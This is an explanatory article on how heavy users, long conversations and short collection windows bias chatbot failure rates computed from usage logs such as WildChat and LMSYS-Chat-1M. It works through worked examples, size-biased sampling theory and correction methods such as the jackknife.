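# How heavy users and long conversations distort AI evaluations built from usage logs, and how to correct for them

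## From a usage log to a score: three ways to average

Researchers and developers test AI chatbots partly on records of real use. They take conversations people have had with a deployed model, judge the replies or give the same messages to a newer model, and report how often something goes wrong or which model does better. These records contain requests that no test author would have thought to write, but some people appear in them far more than others. A message picked at random is five hundred times as likely to come from someone who sends five hundred messages a month as from someone who sends one. A score computed from random messages therefore reflects heavy users more than typical ones, and long conversations more than short ones. The size of this distortion depends first on what the evaluator averages over.

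A *usage log* is a stored record of real conversations between users and a deployed model. Each user has one or more conversations, each made up of one or more turns. A *turn* here means one user message together with the model's reply. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of what users do after a model refuses them, instead numbers every message separately, so a user's second message is turn 3. A *heavy user* contributes many more turns or conversations than the average user in the same log.

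### What evaluators take from a log

One product of a usage log is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts that every model answers and a judge scores. *WildBench* (2024) takes its tasks from real users' conversations and includes up to four turns of history. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) starts with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, and selects 500, two from each of 250 randomly chosen clusters of prompts. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) built *K-Bench* from the logs of their own company's scientific assistant. They drew 200 of about 18,000 sessions uniformly at random, kept only the first message of each, with its attachments, and then dropped 22 sessions that did not run to completion under all nine models. The initial draw keeps long sessions from counting more than short ones, but a scientist with forty sessions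 still has forty times the weight of a scientist with one.

Logs also supply red-team prompts, which try to make a model produce harmful output. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) picked the top five attempts against each of ten models and ran these 50 conversations on several models. An automatic moderation filter flagged the replies of Llama-2-13B-chat in 16% of cases and those of Alpaca-13B in 74%.

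The third product is the preference vote. In Chatbot Arena's "battle" mode, a visitor chats with two anonymous models side by side and votes for the one that responds better. The site's operators turn these votes into a leaderboard. Because users both write the prompts and judge the responses, a heavy voter influences the mix of prompts as well as the verdicts.

### The public logs

Companies keep most usage logs private, and much of the published work relies on two public ones. WildChat gave users free access to ChatGPT through a public web application if they agreed to have their transcripts collected anonymously. Its first large release held about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, and a later one, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) is a typical use of WildChat. The study removed non-English, adversarial and explicit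 material, among other exclusions, then sampled 100,000 of the remaining conversations at random, which gives each conversation equal weight regardless of who held it.

WildChat is useful here because it records, at least roughly, who wrote each conversation and when. According to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), a study of response times, the log gives the time of every reply to the second and a hashed IP address, a code that stays the same whenever the same address returns but doesn't reveal it. An analyst can use the hash to group conversations by user, though several people may share an address, as in an office or a university. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) therefore removed addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and addresses with more than 161 conversations. The filter removed 3,099 addresses and their 677,000 conversations, a sign of how concentrated the log is. It will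 also have removed any individual who had more than 161 conversations.

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from the website that hosted Chatbot Arena and a demonstration of the open model Vicuna. Between April and August 2023, visitors could use 25 models there for free without registering. Zheng and colleagues released a million of the conversations, each with a conversation identifier, the model's name, the text, a language tag and the output of a moderation filter. They counted 210,479 users by IP address, an average of 4.8 conversations per user. But the release has no user identifiers and, as Kireyev notes, no timestamps, so nobody outside the project can find out whether most users held about five conversations or a few held thousands. Zheng and colleagues also found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in batches, so some of the heaviest users may not have been people.

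Newer logs involve different trade-offs. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude published through share links. These conversations are much longer than those in the two older logs, but people choose what to share, and probably share what they think went well or is worth showing. The paper also gives counts for the older logs, so the three are easy to compare.

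| Log | Conversations | Turns | Turns per conversation | Users | Timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat-4.8M (public version) | 3,199,860 | 5,167,182 | 1.61 | 1,833,730, by hashed IP address | yes |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 | 2,020,000 | 2.02 | 210,479, but no identifiers released | no |
| ShareChat | 142,808 | 660,293 | 4.62 | counted for Perplexity only | ChatGPT and Grok only |

The public version of WildChat-4.8M leaves out conversations that a filter flagged as toxic. To study refusals, Kireyev had to use a restricted version that includes these conversations, and anyone looking for red-team prompts would need it too.

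None of these logs represents chatbot use in general. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to identify which of seven public collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The collections differ in much more than length. When Suh and Chang compared pairs of collections and matched them on topic, purpose, style of follow-up, number of turns and amount of user text, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points and stayed at 75% or higher. Reweighting the users in a log cannot make up for users who are missing from it.

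### Three rates

Suppose a judge has marked every turn in a log as a failure or not, where a failure can be any behaviour of interest, such as a false statement or an unsafe reply. The label $y_{ijt}$ is 1 if the model fails on turn $t$ of user $i$'s conversation $j$, and 0 otherwise. The log has $N$ users, user $i$ has $C_i$ conversations, and conversation $j$ of user $i$ has $T_{ij}$ turns.

The *per-turn rate* counts every turn equally. It is the number of failed turns divided by the number of turns:

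$$R_{\text{turn}}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\sum_t y_{ijt}}{\sum_i\sum_j T_{ij}}$$

For the *per-conversation rate*, the evaluator first works out what fraction of the turns failed in each conversation, and then averages those fractions over all conversations:

$$R_{\text{conv}}=\frac{1}{\sum_i C_i}\sum_i\sum_j\left(\frac{1}{T_{ij}}\sum_t y_{ijt}\right)$$

The *per-user rate* does the same one level up. Each user gets a personal failure rate over all their turns, and the evaluator averages the personal rates:

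$$R_{\text{user}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\left(\frac{\sum_j\sum_t y_{ijt}}{\sum_j T_{ij}}\right)$$

(One could also average within each user by conversation. The result differs only if a user's long and short conversations fail at different rates.)

Each rate corresponds to a way of drawing a sample. Drawing a turn at random from the whole log estimates the per-turn rate. Drawing a conversation at random and then a random turn from it estimates the per-conversation rate. Drawing a user at random and then one of that user's turns estimates the per-user rate. LMSYS-Chat-1M allows the first two procedures. The third needs user identifiers, so of the two older logs only WildChat allows it, using IP addresses as a proxy for users.

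### An invented log

An invented log of 100 users over four weeks shows how much the three averages can differ. Ninety light users each hold one conversation of 2 turns, and ten heavy users each hold ten conversations of 8 turns. The model fails on 5% of the light users' turns and 1% of the heavy users' turns, perhaps because heavy users have learned to phrase requests in a way the model handles well.

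| Invented log | Users | Conversations | Turns | Failure rate per turn | Failed turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light users | 90 | 90 | 180 | 5% | 9 |
| Heavy users | 10 | 100 | 800 | 1% | 8 |
| All | 100 | 190 | 980 | | 17 |

The heavy users are 10% of the users, 53% of the conversations and 82% of the turns. The three rates follow:

- Per user: (90 × 5% + 10 × 1%) / 100 = 4.6%
- Per conversation: (90 × 5% + 100 × 1%) / 190 = 2.9%
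- Per turn: 17 / 980 = 1.7%

All three lines use the same model, log and judge's marks. If the model had failed equally often for both groups, the three rates would have been equal despite the very unequal use. The next section gives the general formula for the gap.

None of the three rates is wrong in itself. An operator who wants to know how many bad replies the service produces should use the per-turn rate, which is 17 failures in 980 turns, or 1.7%. Distortion arises when someone computes one rate but reports it as another. If the operator samples turns at random, finds a failure rate of 1.7% and reports that the typical user sees failures in 1.7% of replies, that understates the typical user's rate by a factor of almost three, because the rate for 90 of the 100 users is 5%. Which rate an evaluation should report depends on its purpose, which a later section discusses.

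The per-conversation rate also has a weakness, because it depends on where someone decides a conversation ends. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 volunteers, which contain more than 1.1 million prompts. People often changed the subject within a session, so the study kept sessions of up to ten prompts whole and split longer ones where consecutive prompts stopped sharing uncommon words. Other reasonable rules would produce different conversations. In the invented log, splitting each 8-turn conversation into two of 4 turns would lower the per-conversation rate from 2.9% to 2.2%, even though the replies, the per-turn rate and the per-user rate would stay the same.

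Published "per conversation" figures often give the share of conversations with at least one failure, not the average failure rate within conversations. Zheng and colleagues count a conversation as unsafe if the filter flags any message in it, and 54,427 of their million conversations qualify. A long conversation has more chances to qualify than a short one. If failures in the invented log occur independently across turns, 9.8% of the light users' conversations and 7.7% of the heavy users' contain at least one failure, even though the heavy users' failure rate per turn is five times lower. Over the whole log the figure is 8.7%, three times the per-conversation rate. The *share of users affected*, the fraction who meet at least one failure in a period, differs from the per-user rate for the same reason.

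*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few real evaluations that report two of these averages side by side. Its released dataset contains the complete conversations of ten people with an AI companion app, and the two heaviest users account for 73% of the 27,218 messages. One test measures how often a keyword search ranks the earlier message that a good reply depends on among its top five results. The search succeeds 24.8% of the time when all test items are pooled and 42.4% when results are averaged by participant. A plausible reason is that a search through a longer history has far more wrong messages to choose from, and the histories range from 115 to 12,627 messages. The participant average is fragile because it rests on at most seven people, since three of the ten contributed no test items that needed earlier material.

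The choice of average can also change a practical conclusion. Behnam and colleagues scored replies from 0 to 2 on how well their content matched a reference reply. When scores are pooled over items, giving the model ten messages found by keyword search appears not to help, with a score of 1.426 against 1.431 for no context. When scores are averaged by participant, the search appears to help a little (1.352 against 1.286), though with ten people the difference may well be due to chance. When the model received exactly the messages it needed, the two averages nearly agreed, at 1.763 and 1.736, so even a log this lopsided does not always produce a large gap.

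## Why heavy users dominate a random draw

Drawing turns at random from a usage log is a form of *size-biased sampling*, because a user's chance of being selected on each draw is proportional to the number of turns they send. How much this bias changes a score depends on how unequally people use the service and on whether the model fails more or less often for heavy users.

### The size-biased distribution

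Let $N$ now stand for the number of turns one user sends, rather than the number of users. A fraction $f(n)$ of users send exactly $n$ turns, and the average user sends $m$. In a log of $U$ users, $Uf(n)$ people send $n$ turns each, so together they write $nUf(n)$ of the log's $Um$ turns. Dividing the first by the second gives the chance that a random turn comes from an $n$-turn user:

$$P(\text{author sent } n \text{ turns})=\frac{n\,f(n)}{m}$$

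*Size bias for one and all* (Arratia, Goldstein and Kochman, 2013) gives the same expression for any nonnegative quantity with a finite, positive mean. It also shows that size bias never lowers the probability of drawing a value above a given threshold. So whatever number of turns an analyst uses to define a heavy user, the people above it account for at least as large a share of the turns as of the users.

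To find how much the author of a random turn writes on average, multiply each $n$ by its new probability and add up. The sum is the average of $N^2$ divided by $m$. Since the average of a square equals the squared mean plus the variance $\sigma^2$, this becomes

$$\frac{E[N^2]}{m}=\frac{m^2+\sigma^2}{m}=m\left(1+\mathrm{CV}^2\right)$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the invented log the mean is 9.8 turns per user and the standard deviation is 23.4, so the CV is 2.39. The author of a random turn therefore sent 65.7 turns on average, almost seven times the mean. No user in the log sent 65.7 turns. The figure mixes the 82% of turns whose authors sent 80 with the 18% whose authors sent 2.

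Class size is an everyday example. In *Variation in Class Size, the Class Size Paradox, and Some Consequences*, Feld and Grofman (1977) studied 737 classes at the State University of New York at Stony Brook in spring 1974. The average class had 40.5 students, with a standard deviation of 65.8, but the average student sat in a class of 147. Both averages are correct, but a lecture with 500 students counts once in the average over classes and 500 times in the average over students. The formula gives 40.5 × (1 + 1.62²) = 147. In the music department the two averages were 55 and 659. A size-biased mean cannot exceed the largest value, so at least one of the department's 30 classes must have had 659 students or more, about 40% of its enrolments. One very heavy user can raise the size-biased mean of a usage log in the same way.

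The theory is older than the paradox and dates to 1934, when R. A. Fisher studied how the way investigators find their cases changes the frequencies they estimate. Rao (1984), in *Weighted Distributions Arising Out of Methods of Ascertainment*, reviews later work, including Rao's general formulation of 1965. If a unit of size $x$ enters the record with probability proportional to $w(x)$, the recorded sizes follow the distribution $w(x)f(x)/E[w(X)]$, where $f(x)$ is the distribution of sizes in the population. Size-biased sampling is the case $w(x)=x$. In 1969 David Cox described it for textile fibres, where longer fibres are more likely to be sampled. Patil and Rao applied the idea to wildlife and human families in 1978. Larger groups of animals are easier to see, as *Uniform convergence of the empirical cumulative distribution function under informative selection* (2012) explains, and interviewers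 at a shopping mall or on a fishing beach are more likely to meet people who stay longer.

Rao tested the theory on lecture audiences around the world by asking students how many brothers and sisters they had. The families of 1,206 male students appeared to be 60% male, because a family with more sons has more chances to send one to a lecture. When Rao left each respondent out of his own family's count, as the size-biased model requires, the share fell to 50.3%. Rao also describes a 1966 survey in Morocco, where tourists interviewed in hotels reported an average stay of 17.8 days, compared with 9.0 days for those interviewed at the border as they left. A tourist's chance of being interviewed in a hotel was proportional to the length of their stay, which raised the hotel average. Planning officials discarded the hotel figure, but a different average of the same answers could have recovered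 the shorter one.

Survey statisticians sometimes introduce size bias deliberately. *Bayesian Inference of a Finite Population Mean Under Length-Biased Sampling* (2019) notes that Hansen and Hurwitz proposed such a design in 1943. The bias does no harm if the analyst knows the sizes and weights the results accordingly. An evaluator who draws random turns and takes a plain average is sampling in the same way but leaving out the weights.

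### What happens to the failure rate

Over-representing heavy users changes a failure rate only if their rate is different. Let $p$ be a user's personal failure rate and let $E$ denote an average over users. A user who sends $N$ turns meets $Np$ failures, so the per-turn rate, total failures over total turns, is $E[Np]/m$. The per-user rate is $E[p]$. The covariance of $N$ and $p$ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, $E[Np]-mE[p]$. It is positive if heavier users tend to have higher failure rates and negative if they tend to have lower ones. Dividing it by $m$ gives the central result:

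$$R_{\text{turn}}-R_{\text{user}}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N,p)}{m}$$

This holds exactly in any log. It is a rearrangement of an identity for ratios that Hartley and Ross published in 1954. *Design-Based Ratio Estimators and Central Limit Theorems for Clustered, Blocked RCTs* (2020) uses the same identity to find the bias in randomised trials that assign whole groups to a treatment. The bias in those trials also depends on how group size varies with the outcome and on how unequal the groups are.

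In the invented log, the average user has 0.17 failures (17 among 100 users). Multiplying the average number of turns per user by the average failure rate gives 9.8 × 4.6% = 0.451. The covariance is therefore 0.17 − 0.451 = −0.281. Dividing it by 9.8 gives −0.029, or −2.9 percentage points, which is the difference between the per-turn rate of 1.7% and the per-user rate of 4.6%.

Class attendance at Stony Brook shows the same arithmetic. Feld and Grofman report that attendance averaged 62% across classes, but only 52% of registered students were attending. The second figure is lower because large classes had lower attendance and count for more in an average over students.

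Drawing more turns does not shrink this gap. A sample of a million turns from a service with the invented log's pattern of use would estimate the per-turn rate of 1.7% very precisely and still miss the per-user rate of 4.6% by 2.9 points. Drawing whole conversations at random removes only part of the gap, because each user then counts in proportion to their number of conversations. Replacing $N$ with the number of conversations in the formula gives a bias of −1.7 points, so the per-conversation rate is 2.9%.

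The covariance equals the correlation between $N$ and $p$ times their two standard deviations. Since a correlation lies between −1 and 1, the bias has a limit:

$$\left|R_{\text{turn}}-R_{\text{user}}\right|\le \mathrm{CV}\times\sigma_p$$

Here $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of users' failure rates. In the invented log it is 1.2 points, so the bound is 2.39 × 1.2 = 2.9 points. The bias reaches this bound because the correlation is perfect when there are only two kinds of user. Real users vary more, so the bias will usually fall well below the bound. The bound is useful when an evaluator knows how unequal use is but has judged too few replies to estimate the covariance. If the CV is 2.39 and users' failure rates have a standard deviation of half a point, the per-turn rate can be off by at most 1.2 points. The evaluator should estimate the spread of the underlying rates rather than the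 raw ones. A user with two turns can only have a raw rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, so chance alone can make the spread look enormous.

The bias is zero if everyone sends the same number of turns, if the model fails equally often for everyone, or if the failure rate each person sees is uncorrelated with how many turns they send. The same log can therefore give an unbiased rate for one behaviour and a badly biased rate for another. For example, heavy users might see as many factual errors per turn as anyone else but far fewer refusals.

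Biostatisticians call cluster size *informative* when it is related to the outcome, where a cluster is a group of related observations, such as one user's turns. *Inference on the marginal distribution of clustered data with informative cluster size* (2018) gives surgery as one example, since specialists who treat many patients may have better results than surgeons who treat few. The paper allows that size may affect the outcome, the outcome may affect size, or a hidden third factor may affect both. *On the Interplay Between Exposure Misclassification and Informative Cluster Size* (2019) compares an analysis that weights every observation equally with one that divides each observation's weight by the size of its cluster. Both estimate the same quantity when size is unrelated to the outcome. Otherwise they estimate different quantities, and collecting more data does not remove the difference.

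Size bias can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second invented model fails on 3% of every user's turns. Its failure rate is lower than the first model's when averaged over users (3% against 4.6%) but higher when averaged over turns (3% against 1.7%). For a comparison, $p$ in the formula becomes the difference between the two models' failure rates for the same user. If that difference is unrelated to how much people write, size bias doesn't affect the comparison, even when it badly distorts each model's own rate. Evaluators who only want a ranking may therefore still get a correct one, but they would need user identifiers to check the condition.

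### Heavy tails

The formulas above treat the CV as a fixed property of a service, but it may not be. Online activity often roughly follows a power law, in which the number of users who send $n$ turns falls in proportion to $n^{-\alpha}$ for large $n$. If $\alpha$ is 2.5, doubling the number of turns divides the number of users by 5.7, which still allows for a few extremely heavy users.

Size bias multiplies the frequency by $n$, which lowers a power law's exponent by one. Rao's table of distributions lists the Pareto, the standard continuous power law, among those that keep their form under size bias. An exponent of 2.5 becomes 1.5, and a power law with an exponent of 2 or less has an infinite mean. So whenever the original exponent is 3 or less, the average number of turns sent by a random turn's author is infinite, even though the average user can send a modest number. Arratia and colleagues'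 formula for the moments explicitly covers this case, giving an infinite size-biased mean exactly when the average of $N^2$ is infinite.

The size-biased mean of a real log is always finite, but for exponents between 2 and 3 it grows with the number of users. Among $U$ users, the heaviest sends roughly $U^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ turns, and the few heaviest users dominate the sum of squares, so the size-biased mean grows roughly as $U^{(3-\alpha)/(\alpha-1)}$. With an exponent of 2.5, a log with a thousand times as many users has a size-biased mean about ten times as high, although the ordinary mean barely changes. A CV estimated from a pilot sample would therefore be far too low for the full log.

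The failure rate always stays between 0% and 100%, but the bound of CV times spread becomes too loose to be useful as the CV grows. The per-turn rate also settles slowly because it depends so much on a few users. If the exponent is below 2, even the mean number of turns per user is infinite. The heaviest user then keeps a substantial share of all turns however large the log becomes, so the per-turn rate depends on who that user happens to be.

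Pure power laws probably overstate the problem. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the number of days on which people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot followed a power law with an exponential cutoff, so the frequencies eventually fall much faster than under a pure power law. A cutoff keeps the coefficient of variation finite. But nobody can be active on more than 183 days in six months, while the number of turns has no such limit, particularly if a script sends them.

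### Short collection windows

Counting each user equally removes the size bias among the people in a log. It does nothing for people who are missing from it, and a log that covers a short period misses light users most. If a user starts conversations at random moments at an average rate $r$, the chance that at least one falls in a window of length $T$ is

$$P(\text{user appears})=1-e^{-rT}$$

Rao discusses a discrete form of this weight function, $1-(1-\beta)^n$, from studies of albinism. A family with $n$ albino children enters the record if investigators notice at least one of them, and they notice each child with probability $\beta$. When $\beta$ is small, the weight is nearly proportional to $n$, so the recorded families are approximately size-biased.

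Suppose the conversation counts in the invented log are average rates, so that 90 people start one conversation every four weeks and 10 people start ten. In one week, a light user appears with probability $1-e^{-0.25}$, or 22%, and a heavy user with probability $1-e^{-2.5}$, or 92%. A one-week log would therefore include, on average, about 20 light users and 9 heavy ones. Heavy users are 10% of all users but 32% of those in the log, which lowers the measured per-user rate from 4.6% to 3.7%.

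| Window (invented log) | Light users seen, of 90 | Heavy users seen, of 10 | Heavy users' share of those seen | Per-user failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.2 | 3.0 | 49% | 3.1% |
| 1 week | 19.9 | 9.2 | 32% | 3.7% |
| 4 weeks | 56.9 | 10.0 | 15% | 4.4% |
| 12 weeks | 85.5 | 10.0 | 10% | 4.6% |

As the window shrinks, each user's chance of appearing becomes proportional to how often they have conversations. The per-user rate therefore approaches the per-conversation rate of 2.9%, even though the evaluator counts each user once. The per-turn rate stays at 1.7%. A week contains about a quarter of each group's turns, so the expected mix of turns is the same in a short log as in a long one.

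The covariance formula still holds if $w$, the chance of appearing, replaces $N$. The bias is then $\mathrm{Cov}(w,p)/E[w]$, which is −0.9 points for one week. The formula for $w$ probably overestimates the chance of appearing, because people tend to use chatbots in bursts, around an exam or a project. Someone whose conversations cluster is less likely to appear in a given week than someone with the same average rate who spreads them out.

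Online companies face a similar problem in A/B tests, which give a new feature to some users at random and compare them with the rest. In *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) imagine a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who each have a 50% chance of visiting on a given day. A one-day test reaches about 150 people, and two thirds of them are daily visitors.

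In Wang and colleagues' model, each user has a fixed chance $a$ of visiting on any day, and the density $g(a)$ describes how these chances vary across users. A user appears in a test of $k$ days with probability $1-(1-a)^k$. The feature's effect may differ between frequent and infrequent visitors but stays the same from day to day. They also assume that users don't influence one another and that the feature doesn't change how often people visit.

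They measure the average effect per user per day, counting days without a visit as zero. People who never visit during the test would have added nothing to the total effect but would have counted among the users, so leaving them out inflates the average. If the true effect is $\Delta$, Wang and colleagues prove that the inflation is approximately

$$\frac{\Delta\,g(0)}{k}$$

where $g(0)$ reflects how many people hardly ever visit. Doubling the length of a test therefore only halves the bias. In their experience many websites have a significant proportion of such users.

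The bias in a failure rate is different because days without a visit do not dilute the rate. Under the same approximation, the bias in a per-user failure rate is $g(0)/k$ times the difference between the average user's rate and the lightest users' rate. It can be positive or negative, and it is zero if the two rates are equal. Wang and colleagues mention a metric of this kind, which averages over each user's active days, and note that the same techniques apply, but they do not derive its bias.

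Their correction, a resampling method called the *jackknife*, relies on the bias shrinking in a known way as the test gets longer. The analyst computes the estimate from all $k$ days, then recomputes it $k$ times, leaving out a different day each time. If the full estimate has a bias of $b/k$, each shorter one has a bias of $b/(k-1)$. Multiplying the full estimate by $k$ and subtracting $k-1$ times the average of the shorter ones cancels $b$.

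Wang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated 14-day tests with 1,000 users in each group and a true effect of 0.333, repeating each simulation 100 times. When the data followed their model, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 on average and the corrected one was too low by 0.002, which is within the simulation's margin of error. They then broke the model's assumptions by adding a novelty effect, which made the feature's influence depend on how many days a person had used the product. The correction reduced the bias from 0.037 to 0.013. A competing method, the block bootstrap, left more bias in both cases, and they could not explain why. They also report that the corrected estimates came closer to the results of longer tests on several real datasets, but they give no figures.

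The jackknife can work on a usage log with timestamps and user identifiers. In the invented log, the expected per-user rate is 3.74% from seven days and 3.65% from six. The corrected estimate is 7 × 3.74 − 6 × 3.65, or 4.3%, which removes about 60% of the error. It doesn't remove the rest because the method assumes a bias proportional to $1/k$, which is a poor approximation when most people write only once in four weeks. The jackknife also increases random error because it multiplies a small difference between two noisy estimates. A longer window is better if the evaluator can get one.

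### Users who leave early

The jackknife and the window formula both assume that each user keeps the same rate of use, but some people try a chatbot, get poor answers and stop. They leave few turns, which contain more failures than average, and extending the window after they stop adds no more turns from them. Because failure causes light use here, use and failure rate have a negative covariance even among people who would otherwise have used the service equally.

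Suppose half of a service's new users see failures on 5% of turns and the other half on 1%. Each failure has the same chance of making a user leave, and users leave for no other reason. Users in the second group then send five times as many turns on average. Across all turns in all users' complete histories, the failure rate is 1.7%, although the average of the users' individual rates is 3%.

Averaging over users introduces its own bias if people leave at their first failure. Every record then ends with a failure, and the shortest records have the highest failure rates. A user with a 5% chance of failure on each turn would show a rate of 16% on average. Evaluators should instead calculate the failure rate separately for new users' first turn, second turn and so on, counting only the users still present at each turn.

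The evidence that failures drive people away is limited and mixed. In *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates wrote between December 2022 and January 2024 and donated to the study. Students tended to use ChatGPT less in the week after they expressed more frustration, revised more prompts or received more inconsistent answers. But in a separate analysis of when students stopped using it altogether, those who received more inconsistent answers were much less likely to stop. The strongest predictor of increased use was an apology from ChatGPT, which usually follows a mistake. Ammari and colleagues argue that students value having an error acknowledged and repaired. A simpler explanation is that students who use a chatbot more encounter more of everything, including errors and apologies. A sample of 36 students is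 too small to settle the question.

A larger study, *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026), links staying to early experience, though not specifically to failure. It followed 7,955 WildChat users through about 140,000 conversations and found that people who phrased their early requests in more varied ways kept using the service for longer. Zhu and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. They also excluded anyone with three or fewer conversations, because they needed enough material to trace a change, so the study leaves out the people who gave up soonest.

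*Adopt ≠ Adapt* found that people who went on to use Copilot on many days completed more of their tasks from their first conversations onwards. Individuals' own completion rates rose by only 0–2% over time, so learning explains little of the difference. We would expect this pattern if people whose first attempts failed gave up, but it would also appear if the eventual heavy users brought clearer tasks from the start. The second explanation is plausible because the automatic judge often marked a conversation as incomplete when the user had no concrete task, such as when someone only wrote "Hi".

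Separating the two explanations would require a log that follows newcomers from their first turn and includes those who never return. Even identifying newcomers is hard. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* had no record of when people first used Copilot, so it treated anyone who had no conversations in the first three months of 2024 as new. By the window formula, an existing user who averages one conversation every three months has a 37% chance of being counted as new.

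## How unequal real logs are, and how heavy users differ

Use is very unequal wherever anyone has measured it, although shared addresses and automated traffic exaggerate the inequality in WildChat. There is less evidence on how behaviour varies with use, which the covariance formula also depends on. Heavy users score higher on some measures and lower on others.

### How concentrated use is

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,743,336 conversations and 2,641,054 users in WildChat-4.8M, counting each hashed IP address as a user. These totals exceed those of the public version, presumably because they include conversations that the toxicity filter removed. Nearly 95% of users had only one conversation, so the other 5% or so had almost half of all conversations. Only 837 users had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

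The average user held 1.8 conversations, with a standard deviation of 247.9. The coefficient of variation is therefore about 138, compared with 1.4 for conversations in the invented log. By the formula for the size-biased mean, the user behind a random conversation held about 34,000 conversations on average. At least one address must therefore have held at least that many, or about 40 a day for all 29 months of the log. A script or a shared network is a more likely explanation than one person.

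*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) filtered out 3,099 addresses. These were about 0.2% of the addresses in the public version but accounted for 677,000 conversations, 21% of the total. They averaged 218 conversations each, against 1.4 for the remaining addresses. Some were probably shared networks rather than heavy individual users.

Software also sends many of the requests. Hicke and Tomlinson call a conversation templated if its first 500 characters match those of at least 99 others. They found 774 such templates, which account for 39% of the conversations in the public version, and the ten most common account for over 15%. The most common, which tells the model to play a character in a gaming group's chat, occurs 200,698 times. Others are for checking job advertisements or reformatting recipe ingredients.

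Removing the heaviest addresses leaves much of this traffic in place. The templates account for about 1.25 million conversations, and the filter removed only 677,000 conversations of any kind, so more than half a million templated ones passed it. Nine of the ten most common templates surged after September 2024, when the number of distinct addresses also jumped and the share of returning users fell. A script that keeps changing its address would produce this pattern. It would look like thousands of light users in the log, so counting every address equally would increase its influence. Hicke and Tomlinson avoided most of the problem by leaving everything from September 2024 onwards out of their main analysis.

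Cleaning a log can make it look much less concentrated. In *Show or Tell?*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2025) took the opening messages from WildChat's first release and dropped messages that made no request and near-identical consecutive conversations, leaving 211,414 requests from 18,964 users. The 2,092 people with at least ten conversations over more than two weeks were 11% of the users and wrote 28% of the requests, a far less uneven split than in the raw log.

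Developers publish fewer figures, but theirs are more reliable because they can identify people by account. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, an OpenAI tool that carries out multi-step programming and office tasks. Fewer than 1% of people active on personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet it produced 16.5% of the output tokens (the units of text a model generates) across Codex and ChatGPT. The average Codex user therefore generated at least 19 times as many tokens as the average person who used only ChatGPT. The gap in turns is probably smaller, because an agent can generate a lot of text from one request.

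Use is uneven even among people given the same instructions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which participants were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28, and a few people used it far more than the rest.

### Heavy and light users of Bing Copilot

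Hicke and Tomlinson made the most detailed comparison of heavy and light users, using two samples of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. To describe the service as a whole, they picked about 1,000 conversations at random from each day, for a total of 175,061. For the second sample, they grouped users by the number of days on which they were active and picked about 250 people for each number from 1 to 49, plus about 250 who were active on 50 days or more. They included every conversation these 11,905 people had during the period, 812,650 in total.

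A simple random sample of 12,000 users would have contained few very active ones. The second sample contains many, but its overall average doesn't describe any particular group of users, so Hicke and Tomlinson compare groups within it. Low-activity users were active on 1 to 10 days, middle-activity users on 11 to 25, and high-activity users on 26 or more. People active on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages per conversation. The groups therefore differ even more in turns than in days, so a random sample of turns over-represents heavy users more than their number of active days would indicate.

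GPT-4o-mini labelled each conversation's subject, the user's purpose and whether the chatbot completed the main task. The table gives the completion rate of high-activity users minus that of low-activity users, in percentage points. Hicke and Tomlinson repeated the analysis on WildChat.

| Purpose | Bing Copilot | WildChat-4.8M, before September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | +19.3 | +3.2 |
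| Translation or conversion | +15.1 | +3.0 |
| Open-ended discovery | +12.8 | 0.0 |
| Analysis | +7.9 | +0.9 |
| Information gathering | +7.5 | +1.7 |
| Text generation | +4.6 | −2.2 |
| Information lookup | +3.6 | +1.4 |
| Image creation | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Website navigation | −4.8 | +15.2 |

On Copilot, heavy users did better for every purpose except website navigation, which mostly means asking for a link to a particular site. Each row compares conversations with the same purpose, so the gaps are not simply due to heavy users preferring easier purposes.

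The completion label is unreliable, however. Hicke and Tomlinson each labelled the same 300 WildChat conversations and agreed on only 62%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.25. The model agreed with one of them on 52% of conversations (kappa 0.29) and with the other on 39% (kappa 0.12). They had deliberately included many conversations that the model had labelled incomplete. After they reweighted the sample to match the real mix of labels, the estimated agreement rose to 72% and 81%, but most WildChat conversations are labelled "completed", which makes agreement easier.

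The labelling errors here may widen the gap in completion between heavy and light users, whereas random errors would shrink it. The model often marked aimless conversations as incomplete, so heavy users may score higher partly because they ask for something definite. Hicke and Tomlinson themselves treat completion as a proxy for how concrete a task is.

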